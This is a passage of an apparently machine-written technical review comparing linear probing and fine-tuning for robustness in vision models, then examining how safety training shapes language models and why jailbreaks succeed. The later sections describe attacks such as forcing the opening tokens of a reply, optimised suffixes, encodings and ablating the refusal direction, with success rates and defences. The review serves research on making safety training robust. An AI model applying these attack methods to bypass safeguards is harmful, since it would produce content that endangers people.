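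| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average, all ten shifts | Unfamiliar | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average, six datasets | Familiar | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Its average lead across all ten was 7 points, but most of that came from DomainNet, where it led by 24 points, and two ImageNet tests, where it led by about 18 points each. The median lead was only 4.5 points. One of those ImageNet tests, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that its makers chose because an earlier classifier got them wrong, so it is more like an attack than the other tests.

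Probe-then-tune's advantage over probing alone also varied across shifts. It scored 5.6 and 10.8 points higher on the two CIFAR-10 shifts, but the two methods were within a point of each other on the other four shifts in the table. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so features learned from larger images probably needed more adjustment.

### How far the features moved

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each Living-17 image, to test the explanation as well as the outcome. The average was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The second figure is smaller, as predicted, but only by 11%, whereas in the theorem features don't move at all in directions outside the training data. Different species of bear look similar, so training on some of them also changes the features of the others.

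Probe-then-tune moved the features by 0.0011 and 0.0009, 17 to 19 times less. Relative to its size, the movement was no more even than before. Probing first may therefore help mainly by reducing the total movement rather than by making it more even.

The theorem also predicts that fine-tuning will do worse than probing on unfamiliar images even if it is stopped early. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing each method's settings and stopping point by its accuracy on those images, which a developer normally couldn't do. Fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below probing's 67.1%.

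### When plain fine-tuning wins

The theory favours probing only if the pretrained features are good and the test images differ substantially from the training images. Two test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, did not meet the second condition because their makers had tried to reproduce the original datasets, and fine-tuning did better on both. To violate the first condition, Kumar and colleagues switched to an older MoCo model that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then scored 71% on unfamiliar Living-17 images, compared with 66% for probing.

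Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found a larger reversal in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They trained 231 vision transformers with seven methods. On DomainNet, where Kumar and colleagues had found their biggest advantage for probing, probing had the lowest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). Methods that updated only some of the weights did about as well as full fine-tuning.

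The pretrained models probably explain much of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, while Li and colleagues used a model trained on 14 million labelled ones. CLIP's training data probably included more sketches and clip art, so its features needed less adjustment. Li and colleagues also scored models differently, by their peak accuracy on the unfamiliar images during training, and did not test probe-then-tune.

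Other recent results on probe-then-tune are mixed. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), many participants train a model together, and each then adapts it to their own data. Probe-then-tune was better than the alternatives at learning the local data while keeping the shared knowledge. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that tuning a whole vision transformer often reduces accuracy when labelled images are scarce, even after probing. It recommends tuning only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

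### Corruption, calibration and shortcuts

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested the same three methods on CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17 using measures of reliability other than accuracy on unfamiliar images. These included accuracy on corrupted images, calibration (whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy) and the ability to recognise images that belong to none of the known classes. Probe-then-tune had the best average rank but trailed on some measures of calibration and on deliberately perturbed images.

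The clearest exception was CIFAR-10. Fine-tuned classifiers scored 74% and 76% on two sets of corrupted images, while probe-then-tune classifiers scored 69% and 68%. Yet fine-tuning had changed the features more. Trivedi and colleagues measured the change with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to each other and equals 1 when the arrangements match. CKA with the pretrained model was 0.68 after fine-tuning and 0.79 after probe-then-tune. If feature distortion alone explained the results, fine-tuning should have done worse.

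Trivedi and colleagues argue that simplicity bias also matters. This is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the label, even when a more complex one would be more reliable. To measure it, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the correct label, but the digit matched that label in at least 95% of training examples. They then tested the classifiers on new pictures with random digits.

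When the digit matched 95% of the time in training, fine-tuning scored 60%, probing 79% and probe-then-tune 84%. When it always matched, fine-tuning scored 27%, probing 77% and probe-then-tune 75%. The fine-tuned model relied mostly on the digit, while the frozen features used in probing still represented both the digit and the picture.

Trivedi and colleagues' remedies change the probing stage, which is cheap because the features stay fixed:

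- Virtual adversarial training perturbs the features in the direction that most changes the head's predictions, and trains the head to keep those predictions stable.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation instead shifts the features to make the head as unsure as possible.
- A "soup" trains several sparse heads and averages their weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of simple features.

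The soup worked best on the pictures with digits, raising probe-then-tune accuracy from 84.2% to 86.7% at 95% matching and from 75.5% to 82.4% at 100%. Gains on ordinary datasets were smaller. None of the three methods improved accuracy on unfamiliar images by more than 0.3 points on Living-17 or DomainNet. On CIFAR-10 they added about 2 points, and virtual adversarial training raised accuracy on both sets of corrupted images by about 5 points without reducing the change in the features.

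That improvement only brought probe-then-tune roughly level with plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Simplicity bias can't explain the original exception either, because fine-tuning was the method most prone to shortcuts in the digit test. A more likely reason is that CIFAR-10 needed larger changes to the features than probe-then-tune made.

### Deliberately perturbed images

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier fail. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, while keeping every change within a limit $\varepsilon$. Typical limits are 4/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range. The main defence is adversarial training, which solves

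$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on image $x$ with label $y$, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the classifier still gets right.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, combined this defence with probe-then-tune. They started with a vision transformer that had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Using perturbed images for both steps, they trained only a new head, then tuned all or part of the network. For comparison, they ran the same tuning from a random head. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five datasets at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

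| Weights tuned with the head | Random head, clean | Random head, robust | Probed head, clean | Probed head, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 | 40.0 | 84.0 | 46.3 |
| Small added modules (adapters) | 77.9 | 42.4 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| LoRA | 77.7 | 42.2 | 81.4 | 44.4 |
| Bias terms only | 79.1 | 43.7 | 81.1 | 44.2 |
| Average | 77.7 | 42.1 | 81.6 | 44.5 |

Starting from the probed head raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. Full tuning gained the most, and much of its gain came from the Stanford Dogs dataset, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. Adversarial probing alone had already reached 45.5% there, so the second stage added almost nothing. On the other four datasets, full tuning gained an average of 2.6 points. On a dataset of bird species, the probed head lowered robust accuracy for all three partial methods.

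To find out where the robustness came from, Hua and colleagues then tuned the robust model on unperturbed images. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, probing kept at least 20 percentage points more robust accuracy than any other method. When they used adversarial training instead, 99% of the final robustness on that dataset came from the new training under full tuning, compared with 13% under probing, where the rest came from the original robust model.

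The robustness inherited from pretraining helped less against larger perturbations. The pretrained model had trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, under a stronger combination of attacks, the probed model scored 73.5% at 4/255, compared with 68.5% for adapters tuned from a random head. At 8/255, the probed model scored 30.9% and the adapters scored 36.3%. Hua and colleagues attribute this reversal to the weaker attacks used in pretraining.

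### When pretraining supplies no robustness

Hua and colleagues found that adversarial probing of an ordinary pretrained model gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both datasets they tested. The other partial methods stayed below 20% on Caltech256, and full tuning did best. CLIP's much larger pretraining dataset did not help. Small changes to the pixels can greatly alter an ordinary pretrained model's features, and retraining the head can't make those features stable.

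Li and colleagues also started from a model without adversarial pretraining and used no adversarial training afterwards. Probing gave the worst trade-off between accuracy and robustness on Stanford Dogs, although Hua and colleagues had found it very effective on that dataset with a robust model. The best trade-offs came from methods that train more parameters than probing but fewer than full tuning. Tuning only the bias terms worked best on the two easiest datasets, and a compact adapter worked best on the three harder ones.

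Stopping training early helped against these attacks. On Caltech256, robust accuracy typically rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, even as clean accuracy improved. Early stopping had done little for fine-tuned models' accuracy on Kumar and colleagues' unfamiliar images, so its benefit may depend on the kind of robustness.

Full tuning can make a model robust even when pretraining did not. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training with a fixed perturbation limit often stopped non-robust pretrained models from learning the task at all. A CLIP vision transformer trained to identify cars with a limit of 4/255 reached only 4.9% clean accuracy and 3.0% robust accuracy. They then used ordinary images for the first 12 of 50 passes through the data, raised the limit steadily until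 the 37th pass, and held it there. With this schedule, the same model reached 86.7% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy.

The gradual increase mattered because switching directly from ordinary images to full-strength attacks usually made accuracy collapse, and it did not recover. Robustly pretrained models still resisted attacks clearly better than ordinarily pretrained ones. On aircraft images, one transformer reached 32.0% robust accuracy with ordinary pretraining and the gradual schedule, while a robustly pretrained version reached 56.5% even at a fixed attack strength.

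### Cheaper training and a stronger attack

Adversarial training is slow, mainly because it must generate a new attack on every image. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started from robust pretrained models and replaced the seven-step PGD attack with a single larger step, which cut training time by a factor of four. On one transformer, robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255.

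They also repeated Hua and colleagues' method on Stanford Dogs. Starting full tuning from the probed head raised robust accuracy by 23.64 points at 4/255 and 11.70 at 8/255. At 4/255, though, adversarial probing alone reached 69.0%, while probing followed by full tuning reached about 65%, so the second stage removed some of the robustness that probing had preserved.

Zhao and Bagchi also tested models on a stronger attack than the one used in training. A network trained from scratch against single-step attacks can lose almost all its resistance to multi-step ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. They did not see this when they started from a robust model and limited pixel changes to 4/255 or 8/255. At higher limits, narrower updates were more stable. Full tuning began to fail at 12/255, whereas adapters were stable up to 12/255, bias-only tuning up to 16/255 and probing up to 32/255.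 These results are limited evidence about new attacks, because both attacks change pixels within the same limit and differ only in how well they search.

### Weight averaging in newer models

Another way to limit the damage is to fine-tune normally and then average the new weights with the pretrained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarity of CLIP's features to those of the pretrained model, again measured by CKA, fell to 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning but was 0.83 after averaging. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's features into components that people can often interpret, and found that only 19% of the original components survived ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 43% after averaging.

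A simple penalty on feature movement during training kept similarity at 1.00 and preserved 67% of the components. Morelli and colleagues found that such penalties already recover most of the lost robustness. These measurements show a large overall change in the features, but they don't establish the uneven change that the theorem describes because they don't compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

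Weight averaging also depends on good pretraining. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that mixing the old and new weights equally improved every baseline method on DomainNet, where CLIP was already strong. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which CLIP did poorly, the baselines did better without the mixing.

Some newer methods don't need the original weights in the average. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) combines several separately trained adapters and reports better robustness to unfamiliar images for both CLIP and DINOv2, another pretrained vision model. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) rescales parts of the weight change in a single fine-tuned CLIP model. This improved accuracy on familiar images and on all five unfamiliar test sets, so improving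 robustness does not always reduce accuracy on the original task.

### What carries over to safety training

The main lesson for safety training is that probing can preserve robustness from pretraining but can't create it. Safety training that doesn't change the features could therefore extend refusals to new wordings if those features already represent the harm. When an attack such as a cipher keeps the features from representing the harm, the developer has to train deeper weights, and probably has to include similar attacks in the training data.

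Since safety training usually comes after pretraining, most language models are more like Hua and colleagues' ordinary image models than their robust ones. The comparison is loose, though, because language models may have useful robustness to rewording without any training against attacks. They have to handle paraphrases and translations to predict text well, whereas ordinary vision pretraining gives almost no protection against tiny pixel changes.

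The digit experiment suggests a separate risk. If alarming words accompany nearly every harmful request in the safety data, a model can learn to refuse based on the words and ignore the intent. It would then refuse harmless requests that contain those words and also answer harmful requests that lack them. Starting from a well-trained head reduced this kind of error in images but didn't remove it. A more direct remedy is to add training examples in which the words and the intent don't match.

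## What safety training changes inside a language model

Safety training seems to change a language model selectively. In small networks trained on artificial data, it added a computation that acted mainly on inputs the network classified as unsafe and had almost no effect on the rest. In the chat models studied, it mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Jailbreaks succeed where safety training has barely changed the model, which fits part of the feature distortion theory but fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that safety data contain too few kinds of input. Defences that widen this range make unfamiliar attacks less successful, though they often increase refusals of harmless requests.

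### A small network with known safety data

In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, each input combines tasks with an object, as in "design a bicycle". The objects are strings of symbols from a random grammar, and each task replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed rule. Neither a task nor an object makes an input unsafe by itself. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not, so the network has to learn which combinations to refuse.

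A small transformer first learned the language and then learned to follow instructions. Safety training taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" symbol, which stood in for a refusal, and to carry out safe ones as before. Jain and colleagues compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y^p\big) - \gamma\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y^l\big)$$

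where $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss, $y^p$ the preferred answer and $y^l$ the unsafe one. It makes the null symbol more likely and the unsafe answer less likely, without DPO's reference copy of the model.

To see whether the network had come to represent safe and unsafe inputs differently, Jain and colleagues calculated the average activation $\mu_S$ for safe inputs and $\mu_U$ for unsafe ones at each layer. (Activations are the numbers that a layer computes from an input.) They then compared each input's distance from the two averages:

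$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

This measure is positive for an input closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The unsafe cluster had stretched along one direction, which accounted for 62% of its total variance, compared with 12% for the largest direction in the safe cluster.

Safety training changed the weights little. Jain and colleagues examined the change $\Delta W$ in the first feed-forward layer of the last two blocks. $\Delta W$ had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output was also nearly at right angles to anything the old layer could produce, much closer to right angles than after ordinary instruction training. The training added a new signal and left the existing ones mostly intact.

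They then attacked the network in several ways. Some inputs mixed safe and unsafe parts. Others used task symbols that were missing from the safety data but meant the same as symbols in it, like a request translated into another language. After DPO, the weakest mixed attack succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected them.

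Part of that resemblance is unavoidable because Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, and an input that gets an answer instead of the null symbol must produce activations fairly similar to those of a safe input in the last layers. The result for $\Delta W$ is more informative because it locates the failure in the new computation, which never started.

### How far this matches the theorem

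Kumar and colleagues' theorem says that fine-tuning a linear layer changes its response only along directions in the training data. But Jain and colleagues' safety data included safe inputs, whose features barely moved. The gradient explains why. Written as a sum over training examples, it is

$$\nabla_B = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top B x_i - y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

Each input $x_i$ contributes to the fine-tuning update in proportion to the network's error on it. The network already handled safe inputs correctly, so they contributed almost nothing and the update consisted mainly of unsafe ones. A jailbreak that resembles a safe input when it reaches the layer overlaps little with that update, so the update barely changes the layer's output for it.

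The features therefore move unevenly, but without the damage described in the theorem, where the head adjusts to the altered features and then makes new errors on inputs whose features stayed the same. The model seems to treat Jain and colleagues' jailbreaks roughly as it would have before safety training. The benefit of that training does not extend to them, just as it does not extend to the second request in the adapted worked example, where the network learned (−1, 1).

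A transformer also has more room for new signals than the theorem's network. That network has fewer features than inputs, and pretraining uses every feature, so fine-tuning has to alter features already in use. A transformer's first feed-forward layer typically has several times as many outputs as inputs, which leaves many output directions free.

Two of Jain and colleagues' results suggest that larger changes from safety training can help a model resist attacks. DPO and unlearning separated the safe and unsafe clusters more than supervised training did, and the resulting networks were harder to attack. They also replaced a layer's weights with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $W$ is the weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change from that training. Exaggerating the change by setting $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised network more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its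 performance on safe inputs.

Amplifying the change required no new data, so narrow data can't be the whole reason the supervised network failed. Its update was already in a useful direction for resisting jailbreaks but was too small. The result also counts against the idea that moving the features less would make a model safer.

### Measurements on released chat models

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But instruction tuning also contributed to the difference between the pretrained and chat versions.

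Formatting can also distort comparisons between a pretrained model and its chat version. A chat model normally receives its input inside a template that marks the user's turn, while a pretrained model receives plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, counted how many directions account for 95% of the squared change in activations between the two versions. Comparing the models in their usual formats inflated the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. When both models received the same template, only 12 directions accounted for that share of the change on harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 17 in Gemma-2-9B, out of more than 3,500 in each.

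Most of this concentrated change had little to do with safety, because its main direction was the same for harmful and harmless requests. Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless requests to isolate the part specific to harmful ones. The remainder aligned fairly well with the "refusal direction", the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match exactly, was 0.86 for Gemma, 0.77 for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen.

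Removing the three largest directions of the overall change cut Gemma's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 0%, Qwen's from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Removing three random directions had little effect. Refusal therefore depends heavily on a few directions, but that isn't evidence of distortion. The small number isn't unique to safety either, since the difference between English and French text in the same models took only about two or three times as many directions.

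Other measurements also suggest that post-training leaves much of a model unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models store facts in largely the same places before and after it, and that the direction separating true statements from false ones stays similar, but that the refusal direction changes. *SafeSteer* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method meant to preserve general ability, compared features on 300 ordinary prompts before and after training and found that they overlapped almost completely. That comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which can hide movement in other directions. It also covered only ordinary prompts, while distortion would show up in the contrast between the harmful requests in the safety data and unfamiliar harmful requests.

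### Safety in the first few words

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a reply starts that way, even a model with no safety training usually continues safely. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 16.4% when Qi and colleagues made its reply start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when they made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

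They also compared the next-token probabilities of the pretrained and chat models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Safety training had made the chat model unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop it from continuing one.

If a model has an 80% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 90% chance of finishing the harmful answer once it has started, the overall risk is 72%. Safety training that lowers only the first probability, to 0.1%, would reduce the risk to 0.09%, but an attacker who can force the opening would raise it to 90%. In practice, Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat in 42.1% of cases by supplying the first five tokens of the answer and in 57.0% by supplying the first 40.

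The training data help explain this. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer, so supervised training contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues add in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the training signal is stronger for early tokens than for later ones.

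Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Align in Depth* that a model's internal states distinguish harmful from harmless text less clearly with each harmful token added to an answer. They trace this weakness to pretraining and argue that ordinary safety training does not correct it.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy adds the missing examples to training. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal. Half the time, the model had to refuse from the start of its reply, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies, which helped preserve its other behaviour.

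| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, third request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The large gains against forced openings are unsurprising, because those attacks resemble the training examples. The other attacks are better tests of transfer. One is the optimised suffix, which is text that a search algorithm adds to a request to make a compliant reply more likely. The recovery training included no such suffixes, and they still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time afterwards. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on tests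 of knowledge, reasoning and coding barely changed. None of those benchmarks is designed to detect over-refusal.

Bach and colleagues repeated the recovery training on the same model. The success rate of forced openings fell from 23.0% to 0.8% and that of optimised suffixes from 51.0% to 1.6%, although the starting rate for suffixes varied widely between runs. At every position in a harmful answer, their own method penalises tokens that the pretrained model still favours more than the chat model does. It reduced the success rate of forced openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The high starting rates show that newer chat models share the weakness.

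### Protecting the opening during later training

The second remedy protects a finished model while someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Qi and colleagues multiply the usual training signal for token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_\theta/p_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the token's current probability and $p_{\text{aligned}}$ its probability in the original chat model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training triples a token's probability, the weight falls to 0.2 at the third position but only to about 0.95 at the tenth.

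Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, compared with 4.6% under the constraint. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rate was 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and summary quality was nearly the same. The constraint did, however, reduce accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

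These results confirm how much refusal depends on the first few tokens, since protecting five of them preserved most of the refusal behaviour. The constraint works only if the developer controls the fine-tuning, as with a paid service, because someone who has the weights can train without it. The constraint also doesn't extend refusals to new kinds of request.

### Too few kinds of input

Safety data generally lacks variety, and the missing recovery examples are one case of this. *Jailbroken* (2023) called the problem "mismatched generalization". A request in an unusual encoding can get past safety training for the same reason, whether or not fine-tuning distorted the features.

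Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that models trained to resist attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They distinguish two sources of error. Training may fail to find the most damaging small change to each training example, or the examples may not represent the full range of prompts. They argue that most defences address only the first.

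To widen the range, Hu and colleagues used a text diffusion model, which can fill in a missing prompt to match a given reply. It generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour, and they kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, about 1,600 in all. They also proved that

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the model's average loss over the full distribution of real prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$ is its average loss over the generated ones, and $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss. The distance between the real and generated distributions is $\varepsilon$, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two averages can differ by at most a tenth of the largest possible gap. The guarantee covers only averages, and an attacker can search for prompts the generator missed.

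### Training on disturbed features

Latent adversarial training also widens coverage, by disturbing the model's internal features during training instead of its prompts. It searches for a change to the activations that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. It resembles adversarial training for images, which changes pixels instead of activations.

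In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) replaced the search with a shortcut based on the refusal direction. They compared the activations of harmful requests before and after four types of attack, and found that all four shifted the activations away from refusal, towards those of harmless requests. When they reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. The later layers could still turn the refusal signal into a refusal, so the failure must have come from the earlier layers that should have produced the signal.

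Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction on some training steps and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Comparing it with ordinary refusal training is useful because both used the same requests and refusals. Each cell below gives the average success rate of the four attacks, then the share of harmless but risky-looking prompts the model refused.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
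|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% / 2.8% | 16.5% / 3.6% | 7.8% / 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% / 7.6% | 41.6% / 11.6% | 18.4% / 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% / 10.8% | 26.5% / 11.6% | 9.2% / 11.3% |

Ordinary refusal training gave Llama no extra protection on average, whereas ReFAT halved the attacks' success rate. Neither kind of training included these attacks, so a model can learn to resist them without seeing similar prompts. ReFAT's remaining failures still look like gaps in coverage, because attacks often succeeded when they got the model to use another language or slang, unlike the plain English instructions that Yu and colleagues used to find the refusal direction.

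The low over-refusal rates need some caution, because training included 150 prompts from the same collection as the test. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much higher over-refusal on OR-Bench when they compared several defences with their own version of latent adversarial training, which trains against many different disturbances at once. Their method searches for disturbances that maximise the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns $c_k$ are the average changes that each disturbance causes in a deeper layer. The norm can't exceed $\sum_k\|c_k\|$ and reaches that limit only when the columns are at right angles, so the search favours disturbances that are both strong and different from one another.

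The next table gives their harmfulness scores (lower is safer). Each pair lists Qwen-2.5-7B first and Llama-3-8B second. The attack that disguises requests as code has its own column because most defences barely lowered its scores.

| Training | Average of six attacks | Code-based attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.5 / 14.6 | 23.3 / 22.3 | 5.6% / 10.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 8.6 / 4.5 | 19.9 / 19.2 | 21.5% / 38.4% |
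| ReFAT | 7.2 / 5.2 | 18.9 / 18.7 | 16.7% / 29.9% |
| Hu and colleagues' generated prompts | 6.9 / 4.2 | 19.4 / 19.0 | 15.4% / 27.4% |
| Many different disturbances | 3.7 / 3.5 | 6.3 / 8.3 | 12.5% / 19.5% |

The broadest training transferred best and was the only kind that greatly weakened the code-based attack. Of the four defences, it also caused the least over-refusal on these two models, although it still roughly doubled the original rates. It gave the best protection on Mistral-7B as well, but there the version with generated prompts refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

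Chen and colleagues also varied the number of disturbances used in training Qwen. Ordinary refusal training, which uses none, fitted its training data fastest and left the model most vulnerable. Training against a single disturbance helped somewhat, and training against the 64 most dissimilar of 512 disturbances worked as well as using all 512. They conclude that variety matters more than number, but the comparison didn't include a set of 64 similar disturbances, so it can't fully separate the two effects.

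According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a safety dataset can lack both refusals for some harmful prompts and enough helpful answers to harmless prompts on the same topics. Having too few helpful answers makes a model more likely to refuse a whole topic. Adding only refusals of harmful prompts could therefore improve results on attack tests while making over-refusal worse.

### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

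Developers can train a reasoning model, such as Olmo 3 Think, to check a request against safety rules before answering. In principle, a model that applies rules should handle unfamiliar wording better than one that has memorised which prompts to refuse.

So far, the evidence that staged safety fine-tuning distorts a model's features and weakens it against new attacks is weak. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested six safety training methods on four open reasoning models, using 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. None of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe reduced harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. On GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 reduced over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to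 71.7%.

The decision to refuse or answer also seems to form before the model writes any reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given a refused request and an answered one, the classifier picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. The word itself predicted refusal much less accurately. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

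These prompts were difficult harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so the study tests transfer to new attacks only indirectly. Reasoning may help more when an attack interferes with the start of a reply. When the openings of replies were forced, Bach and colleagues' training of Qwen-3-8B raised the number of safe replies that included explicit reasoning about safety from 9 to 196 out of 384. They trained the model on later tokens generally, so the reasoning may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

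### Separating distortion from narrow data

The successful defences don't show which explanation is right, because training on disturbed activations exposes a model to more internal states and probably changes its features too. A clearer experiment would separately vary the range of the training data and how unevenly the features move, then test kinds of attack absent from all the training.

| Change to safety training | Expected if distortion is the cause | Expected if narrow data are the cause |
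|---|---|---|
| Same data, more even feature movement | Fewer new attacks succeed | Little change |
| More kinds of input, equally uneven movement | Little change | Fewer new attacks succeed |

Both could be true, and then each change would help. Adding more examples of the same kind would be a useful control, since a broader dataset is often also larger. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) uses part of this design. It trains models on either 800 or 5,000 harmful instructions, alongside harmless ones, and tests each model on one familiar and four unfamiliar types of attack.

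The experiment also needs to measure how the model's features move. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) fits a linear map, plus a constant, from a model's features before safety training to its features afterwards. Fitting one map to familiar harmful requests and another to new attacks would show whether the features moved differently for the two groups. The model should already follow instructions before safety training, and both versions should receive the same chat template.

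A detector could show whether a model's features still contain a warning signal during an attack. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) trains one on about 5,500 prompts, with jailbreaks filtered out, and tests it on unseen attacks. Detectors for harmful intent, trained in the same way on a model's features before and after safety training, would give direct evidence on whether that training distorts the features. If the later detector missed attacks that the earlier one caught, safety training would have made harm harder to detect from the features. If both detectors worked equally well and the model still complied, the information would have survived but the model would not be acting on it.

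The comparison should also hold over-refusal constant, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind would resist new attacks regardless of how training changed its features.

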